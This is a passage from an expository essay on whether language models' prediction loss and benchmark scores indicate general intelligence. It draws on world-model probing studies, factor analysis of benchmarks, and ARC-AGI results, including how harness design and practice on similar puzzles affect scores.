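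Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using questions about conversations. Among models with equal loss on C4 text, those trained on RedPajama did better on the questions, but among models with equal loss on program code, those trained on C4 did better. The likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so its models can predict code well without being any better at conversation.

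The 39% figure is the share of tasks with a predictable trend, but a lower loss may also help with many of the others. For example, an ability that appears late counts as unpredictable even though models gain it as their loss falls. Some trends were also missing because the models being compared were too alike. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses covered only a narrow range, while another set with a wider range showed a clearer one. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually make such predictions more reliable.

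Averaging partly explains why this finding differs from the near-straight line in the comparison of 31 models. Irregularities in single tasks tend to cancel out in an average, and that comparison also left out weak models, whose scores are the noisiest. Training data probably explains much of the remaining difference. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss corresponded closely to ability when the training data stayed the same, even if the models' size and design changed.

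| What differed between the models | How loss related to their scores |
|---|---|
| Size and amount of text, with the same kind of data | Models with equal loss had nearly equal scores on 12 tests |
| Training method, near the lowest possible loss | Models with almost equal loss were about 7 points apart |
| Training data | The better model at equal loss depended on the text used to measure loss |
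| Nearly everything, across 31 public models | Average scores were typically about 3 points from a straight line |

Not every reduction in loss, then, brings broader ability. But there is good evidence that among models trained in ordinary ways on similar data, a lower loss usually goes with higher scores on a wide range of written tests. Loss is a fairly reliable guide for comparing two versions of the same model. It is less reliable for comparing models from different companies, especially if the difference in loss is small or the text used to measure it has little to do with the task.

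### Models that predict better than people

Comparing models with people is another way to test how much general ability a given loss indicates, because people's general abilities are well known. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people played a version of Shannon's guessing game with tokens from web pages instead of letters. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant.

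Practice made little difference. Seven people who played for about five hours each still scored between 26% and 32%. Tokens did put people at a disadvantage, because many are word fragments that people wouldn't naturally guess. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably.

Language models are trained to lower their prediction loss, which depends on the probabilities they assign, and accuracy doesn't quite measure this. People can't give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so a second experiment asked 54 people to judge which of two tokens was likelier, and by how much. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the participants' loss from these answers and again found that people did worse than fairly small language models. This estimate is rougher than the accuracy comparison because it assumes that people answer the betting-style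 questions optimally.

Beating people at next-token prediction did not show that a language model had matched them at other tasks, since in 2022 even GPT-3 was generally worse than people at answering questions and writing programs. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may have predicted better partly because they store more general knowledge than any person can. A person reading a news story can't recall how often thousands of obscure names appear on the web, but a model that has stored these frequencies can predict better each time a name is mentioned. The paper also points out that a good predictor may still plan badly.

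The experiments support the suggestion from Mahoney's table that a model can match people at prediction without general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence against the claim about increments, because a model can pass people at prediction early and still gain other abilities as its predictions improve further. Later models, which had lower losses and further training, were much better at answering questions and programming.

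### After reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues tested only models that had not been further trained to answer requests, because after that training a model is no longer a general-purpose compressor of text. Its loss on web pages may get worse while it becomes more useful. Its loss from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, could still indicate how much it will gain from later stages.

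In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues studied this question using chess, where a program can check every move. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games. They then trained the models on examples of reasoning about puzzles, written as sequences of moves, and finally used reinforcement learning on more puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

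Models with a lower loss on human games solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues ranked the models from lowest to highest loss and from highest to lowest puzzle score. The two rankings matched closely, with a correlation of 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a great deal. Models that had seen more games during pretraining also improved faster. Surprisingly, loss predicted scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores just before. Reinforcement learning may have brought out abilities that the models had already acquired but couldn't yet use reliably.

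Part of the evidence fits that explanation. Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Using the same computing power for more pretraining often raised that chance more. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning did more than reinforce moves that were already likely. It sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, though it also made some wrong moves more likely.

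Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, and those with lower loss did better at mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. Both experiments tested models on the subject they had learned to predict, chess in one and mathematics in the other. The experiments show that the link between loss and ability can persist after reinforcement learning, but not that lower loss on chess games or mathematical text would help with anything else.

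Scores from the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning can be more misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes models that trained repeatedly on the same worked examples. The repetition raised their scores at that stage but sometimes made them perform worse after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3 models, better scores at this stage made no difference to the final result. How often a model solves a problem at least once in several tries may be a more useful sign. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models that did better on this measure before reinforcement learning generally did better on it afterwards too.

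Longer pretraining doesn't always help later training either. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robots, cites 2025 work by Springer and colleagues in which prolonged pretraining made language models respond worse to further training. It also cites an earlier finding that a robot control program chosen by its loss on recorded actions can be much worse than one chosen by letting the robot try the task. A small error in predicting one movement may matter little in a recording but leave a real robot in a position it can't recover from.

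Developers can also make a system more capable without changing the model, by adding tools such as a search engine or a program that checks its answers. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) propose measuring the whole system by the number of extra bits it needs to reproduce a text or another acceptable answer. The added components reduced that number in five small experiments, including one that let the system look up documents before answering questions. The model's own prediction loss, measured without the tools, would have stayed the same.

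## Does a good predictor learn the structure behind its data?

A pupil who has memorised all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100 will score the same on any test of those sums as a pupil who has learned to carry, but only the second pupil can work out 347 + 286. Similarly, a language model may meet its objective by learning the process that produced its data, or by learning many local regularities that each hold for part of the data. Models that differ in this way can have the same prediction loss and still behave very differently in new situations.

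*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how little a program may need to know to predict well. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

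Researchers therefore look for a world model, meaning an internal record of the situation behind the data and of how that situation changes.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence that a predictor can learn such a model comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and capture each other's discs by trapping them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, each given only as the name of a square. They didn't give it the board or the rules, but it learned to continue a list with a legal move.

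Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a simpler program that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a network. A probe that could combine the numbers in complicated ways recovered the contents of the board with high accuracy, but a linear probe, which only adds them up with fixed weights, did poorly. When the researchers altered the numbers to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves could change to match.

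*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, explained why linear probes had done poorly. The earlier researchers had looked for black and white discs, but the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. If it stores +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc that nobody captures switches between +1 and −1 every turn, so no fixed weighting of that number can identify it as black. With the labels "mine" and "yours", linear probes worked, and simple arithmetic on the network's internal numbers was enough to control its moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuan and Søgaard, extended the work to seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples.

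Other researchers doubt that the network has one coherent model of the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello network used a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules. This is compatible with the probing results, because enough separate rules could produce the right board most of the time.

What a network learns also depends on its training games. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues compared a network trained on artificial games with one trained on championship games. Different openings can lead to the same position, after which the same moves are legal. The first network usually treated such openings alike, but the second usually didn't, although the two had scored about equally on earlier tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the first still played almost perfectly legal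 games and the second failed immediately. Champions avoid most legal moves, so a network can probably predict their games quite well from the players' habits.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues ran a larger test on routes through Manhattan. They calculated the shortest route between the start and end points of each of a set of real taxi rides, and wrote each route as a series of directions such as "east" and "north". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A network trained on these directions chose a legal turn almost every time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. A probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

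The network did much worse on tests of whether its choices were consistent. Two cars at the same intersection with the same destination have the same legal routes ahead of them, even if they arrived by different roads. The network scored 0.10 on a measure of whether it treated such cars alike, where the true map would score 1. It also identified only a fifth of the continuations that were possible from one place but not from another.

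This mattered as soon as the network had to leave its planned route. It normally completed 99% of its routes legally, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and fewer than one in ten when they replaced 10%. Drivers with an accurate map could have planned a new route from wherever they were.

A network trained on random journeys did far better. It completed 97% of its routes even when the researchers replaced half its turns, and it distinguished places almost perfectly. It was also larger than the first network and had about 40 times as much training text. But a third network, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, did about as badly as the first, although it was as large as the second and had 14 times as much text as the first. The variety of the journeys is therefore a more likely explanation than network size or the amount of text.

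Even the network trained on random journeys had an incoherent map. When the researchers drew the streets that its directions implied, some had impossible orientations and others needed flyovers. They then added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes in using a good map could not explain the network's incoherent one.

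General language models were similarly inconsistent. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring only 0.21 for consistency.

### Kepler's network and Newton's

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law also explained the motion of moons, comets and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

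Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using a small sample of correct answers. Its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its force predictions in five groups of simulated systems, and found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law all five times.

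Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and ten of the forces on it, and asked for the remaining forces. The results were mostly poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model could have known Newton's law and failed to see that it applied.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the first network's failure to the way it received the positions. The earlier researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network started with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never learned a good map of space, so it could not calculate distances or forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to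 stop small errors from building up.

What the new network learned depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the forces less well. With only two, the probe recovered the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The reason is that, over a short time step, a planet moves approximately like this:

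next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line in one time step, it will reach 14 in the next if no force acts on it. If it reaches only 13.9, a force caused the 0.1 difference. A network given only two positions must calculate this correction to predict the next one, but a network given 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

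The network that fitted ellipses learned the less general law but made better predictions, because noise affected it less. The researchers also supplied part of Newton's insight when they limited the other network to two positions. The experiment answers the claim that such networks can't represent forces, but it gives little reason to expect that better prediction alone will lead a network to the more general law.

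### Slipping back to the familiar

A model's mistakes can also show what it has learned. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) predicted that language models would be more accurate when the right answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where this should make no difference. One task was decoding simple ciphers. If a cipher moves every letter one place forward in the alphabet, moving each letter back turns "dbu" into "cat" and decodes any other string, however unusual. But the models were more accurate when the answer was likely text.

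A model that has learned the cipher's rule can still replace the right word with a more common one. Suppose its decoding favours the right word by 4 to 1, but the common word is ten times as likely to appear there in ordinary text. If the model combines these odds, it will favour the common word by 10 to 4. So the result shows that the frequency of text affects the answers, but not that the model hasn't learned the rule. The effect also depends on a model making a fair number of errors, so it could shrink as models improve.

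Leading models still reverted to familiar physics in 2026. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on worlds whose physics differed from ours. In one invented world, force was proportional to speed instead of acceleration. Another followed Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, had unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. The models read everyday descriptions of what happened in each world, worked out rules, and used them to predict new cases.

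The models passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World, they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they used real physics. Suppose a car's stopping distance in an invented world doubles when its speed doubles. In real physics, it roughly quadruples. A model that used real physics would correctly predict that the faster car needs more room, but would overestimate how much.

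Fifteen runs per world is a small sample, and a run counted as a pass only if the model got through every required stage. The six passes in the first world are hard to explain as recall of textbook physics, so the models could reason from unfamiliar rules, though not reliably. When Zhang asked them to review their work, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

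### The same picture from two networks

Two networks can differ internally even if they give the same output for every possible input. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

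One of the networks drew a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained a second network in the usual way to draw the same skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing one particular internal number smoothly opened the skull's mouth. Changes to the second network mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

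Kumar and colleagues called the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent of it. They suggested that large language models might have the same defect, and that it would do the most harm where training examples are scarce, including at the edge of human knowledge. This was a hypothesis, since a network that draws one skull is very different from one trained on a large share of all human writing.

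A later experiment connected this kind of organisation to learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) used the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. A well-organised network can store one slope, *k*, and use it on both sides:

*y* = *k* × |*x*|

If further training on positive values of *x* changes *k* from 1 to 1.1, the output for negative values changes to match, and the network gives 3.3 at *x* = −3 without having trained there. In a badly organised network, the same training can distort the output for negative values. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on one side of zero, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one. Their hand-built, well-organised networks preserved the shape of the other side much better than ordinary trained networks did, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage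 with pictures.

The well-organised networks had an advantage only when their organisation allowed for the change. An asymmetrical pattern, or too large a jump in slope, could ruin them too. Nobody has shown how far these results extend to language models.

### The broken inference

Most people judge a language model by talking to it, without seeing its internal organisation. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argued that they often make a "broken inference". If a person says the right things about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, listeners can reasonably conclude that the person has a feel for the objects it describes, and can recognise the same structure in a new setting or work out what would still be true without one of its properties. Benson-Tilsen thought the same sentences from a language model did not support this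 conclusion.

His reason was that developers optimise models for short tasks that are easy to score and have many examples. The best signs that someone has an understanding they can extend tend to appear in long tasks that are hard to score and have few examples. A model could therefore become fluent without acquiring the ability that fluency indicates in a person.

Fluent talk about category theory could be much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose 90% of people who understand category theory can talk well about it, but only 1% of people who don't understand it can. Fluent talk then multiplies the odds that a person understands it by 90. Suppose a model that understands it would also talk well 90% of the time, but a model that doesn't would still do so 60% of the time because it has trained on the textbooks. Fluent talk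 then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which leaves open whether the model understands category theory.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) proposes an explanation for why the inference works for people. Nobody can watch a doctor or a pilot in every situation, so people look for quicker signs of competence, such as a clear explanation or a good answer to a "what if" question. These signs are reliable because it is difficult, at least for humans, to keep producing them without a mental model of how the parts of a subject fit together. The qualification "at least for humans" makes this account compatible with Benson-Tilsen's objection.

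Their account also revises the old claim that to understand is to compress. Kepler used the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to find three short laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by inventing abbreviations, without learning anything about the planets. Like the Hutter Prize rules, Queloz and Beckmann count the length of the model as well as that of the compressed data. Suppose the records contain 10,000 positions at 40 bits each:

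| Method | Length of the model | Bits per position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0 | 40 | 400,000 bits |
| Shorthand | 1,000 bits | 25 | 251,000 bits |
| Kepler's laws | 5,000 bits | 8 | 85,000 bits |

Both methods save space by finding a pattern, but the shorthand relies on patterns in the notation, while Kepler's laws describe patterns in the planets' motion. If someone rewrote the records in a different notation, the shorthand would be useless but the laws would still hold. One way to test a language model is therefore to present the same facts in different forms. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models made inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when its written form changed, apparently because part of what they had learned was about the notation.

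Queloz and Beckmann think a model can fall between understanding the world and merely compressing words. Grammar, for example, is a deeper pattern than word frequency, although both belong to language. In their view, a model understands a subject more deeply if it is more compact, more accurate and covers more cases. By this standard, the network that fitted ellipses had some understanding of orbits, but less than Newton. They add that a system trained only to predict doesn't need to be simple enough for people to follow, so it may reach an "opaque understanding". A network with a tangle of rules inside it may therefore still understand something.

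Their account is a good argument that compression can involve understanding, but researchers still have to find out by experiment which patterns a particular model has learned.

### What each test can establish

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from the moves itself. Researchers can guard against this by using simple probes and testing them on an untrained network as well. In the Manhattan experiment, a linear probe identified the intersection 91% of the time in the trained network and 10% in an untrained one, so training had made the location much easier to read. Yet the trained network still failed on detours. An unsuccessful probe is also inconclusive, since researchers may have looked for "black" when the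 network stored "mine".

Changing the stored information is a stronger test. If altering the board stored inside Othello-GPT changes its moves to match the altered board, the network must be using that information, at least in the positions tested. It could still rely on other rules in other positions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found hints that the network used several mechanisms to find legal moves late in the game.

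Consistency tests don't require access to a network's internal numbers. Repeated failures, like those in Manhattan, are good evidence that a model doesn't reliably act on one coherent map. But they don't rule out that the model has an accurate map of some neighbourhoods, or a better map that it uses only on certain tasks.

Transfer tests are the most relevant to general intelligence because they measure whether learning one task helps with another, but their results depend heavily on the new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello networks further on small sets of arbitrary labels, giving identical boards the same label. Networks that had first learned to predict moves were no better than networks without that training at treating identical boards alike, and were worse at telling different boards apart. On a more natural task, identifying which colour had more discs, earlier training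 on moves raised the same type of network's accuracy from 75% to 96%.

When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This suggested that the networks had learned the parts of the board they needed to predict the next move. A test for the complete board would have missed this.

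## Do scores on many narrow tests measure generality?

A single test can overstate what a model has learned or miss part of it, so researchers often combine the results of many tests. If the models that do well at reading comprehension also tend to do well at programming and mathematics, a single underlying ability might explain most of their success.

Psychologists have argued over the same idea in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that pupils who were good at one school subject tended to be good at others. He attributed this to a general factor, which he called *g*, and developed factor analysis to measure it. Given a table of scores, the method finds one number for each person and one weight for each test that together reproduce the table as closely as possible. If a pupil's number is 2 and the weights are 0.9 for mathematics and 0.4 for drawing, her predicted scores are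 1.8 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average in mathematics and 0.8 above average in drawing. The closer such predictions are to the real scores, the more of the variation between people the factor accounts for.

In 2023 David Ilić applied factor analysis to the scores of language models, including 1,232 from a public leaderboard, and found that one factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. Many models on that leaderboard were modified copies of the same few originals, so they provided much less evidence than the same number of independently built models would have. In the same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors described the scores better than one. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

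Even a strong general factor need not reflect a single ability, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. Suppose people have three unrelated skills, which vary equally, and each of three tests draws on a different pair. Any two tests share one skill, so their scores correlate at 0.5, and a single factor fits all the correlations perfectly even though no skill is used in all three tests.

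### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, condenses many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch assumes that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It then looks for the values that best fit all the available scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model 2 units below it should score 12%.

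A benchmark becomes useless for comparing new models once they all score nearly 100% on it. The index avoids this problem because it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. But the formula is based on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model. A model that was excellent at mathematics and very poor with images would get a middling value, which would predict neither result. A smoothly rising index is therefore not independent evidence that models have a general ability.

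### Two skills that look like one

Comparing models from different years can produce a general factor out of nothing. Suppose that translation and arithmetic are unrelated skills, but developers improve both every year. Each cell in this table gives a model's score for translation, then for arithmetic:

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
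| 2024 | 35, 35 | 35, 45 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 |
| 2025 | 55, 55 | 55, 65 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 |
| 2026 | 75, 75 | 75, 85 | 85, 75 | 85, 85 |

Within any year, a model's translation score does not predict its arithmetic score. Across all 16 models, however, the correlation between the two scores is 0.95, and one combined score accounts for 98% of the variation. This combined score, or "factor", reflects only the model's year. Differences in budget could have the same effect, since a rich company can afford to work on both skills.

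Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar age and cost, or by controlling the training themselves, as Du and colleagues did. Their models' gains on 12 tests are better evidence of a shared cause inside the models than leaderboard scores are.

The choice of tests matters too. People have to be able to build and grade a benchmark, and once it becomes popular, developers can tailor their models to it. If a company pays experts to write practice questions in the style of 20 well-known benchmarks, its model's scores on all 20 may rise together, and the general factor with them, without any improvement on a twenty-first. Adding more tests of the same kind makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the tests better at measuring what they are supposed to measure.

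### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In 2019, François Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill through enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from those it had prepared for. For example, someone who learns Portuguese in 200 hours has learned more efficiently than someone who takes 1,000, unless the faster learner already spoke Spanish.

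Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the coloured grids on which Liao and Gu tested CompressARC, to put this idea into practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They assume only what nearly all children learn by about age four, for example that objects persist and can be counted. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In a study cited in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), the average online worker solved 77% of a public set.

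AI systems did badly for nearly five years. In 2024 the best open-source entry in a public contest reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains further on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. OpenAI's o3 then reached 87.5% by generating a great deal of written reasoning. Hackett's complaint about o3's cost soon became much weaker. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 had needed $200 a puzzle to score 75%, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched this score for about 49 cents.

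ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format, but its puzzles combine more rules, apply them differently depending on context, and are harder to solve by trying every possibility. At least two people solved each puzzle, though Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person scored 60%. On an early leaderboard from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, the best model scored 8.6%.

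Many of the systems that improved on this used what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. The system proposes a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples, and uses the errors to revise it. One such loop, built by the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

| Test | What the solver must do | An early AI score | A later AI score |
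|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 53.5% (contest entry, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infer several interacting rules | 8.6% (Claude Opus 4) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Discover the rules and goal of a game by playing it | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

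In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues noted that every type of system scored two to three times lower on the second version than on the first, and took this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in combining rules. Five months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored only 7 percentage points lower on the second version, so the weakness was not fundamental to the leading models.

### Games without instructions

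ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, although people had solved all 135 games.

These scores compare how many actions an AI and a person need to complete each level, so they are not percentages of games won. For each level, ARC Prize divides the person's number of actions by the AI's, squares the result, and caps it at 1. The person in this comparison was the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. ARC Prize counts only actions that change the game, so reasoning between moves doesn't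 lower a model's score, however long it takes.

Squaring makes some improvements look larger than they are. A system that needed three times as many actions as the person on every level would score 11%, and one that needed 1.25 times as many would score 64%. The formula also gives most people a low score. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

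Even so, the models improved quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

In the more favourable of ARC Prize's two testing setups, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also wrote itself notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions to take in what order. These notes are some evidence that it was building a model of each game, since planning those actions depends on knowing how the game's parts behave.

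### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves, and controls what information it retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It carries forward the visible notes that the model saves, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history.

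OpenAI had drawn attention to this problem in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both features switched on, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. Developers and customers already used these settings for other work. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra showed an even larger effect:

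| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with its memory preserved than at the highest setting without preserved memory. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run, probably because a model that has lost its reasoning must work out the game again before each move.

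A fair comparison between models has to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

A harness can also contain the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer.

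By that rule, 99.9% is a legitimate score, and it is the better guide to how well Astra can learn these games, because a person playing them doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still believes that a future system with artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to win with visible notes alone. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this standard, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the real world has neither.

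### Practising on similar puzzles

Part of the rise in ARC scores may come from practice. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles secret so nobody can memorise the answers, but this doesn't stop a model from learning the style of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with the first two versions, deliberately or by accident. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC. They concluded that the model had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC data, and that this helped it, but they could not say by how much.

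The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format was public. ARC Prize credited the model's score to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games, called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less over Claude Opus 4.8. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. One would expect this if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on similar games, although the results can't show whether it did.

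To measure the effect of practice, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training included ARC-like puzzles, and then test both. Only a company would have the resources to do this, and it would have little commercial reason to.

Chollet counts prior experience against a learner's efficiency, so practice makes ARC scores a weaker measure of efficiency in his sense. To reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the winners of the 2025 contest generated hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles for training, while people did better after a few examples. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts every action within a game but nothing the model did before the game started. Astra's result therefore shows that it learns a new game very quickly, but not how much practice at similar games it needed first.

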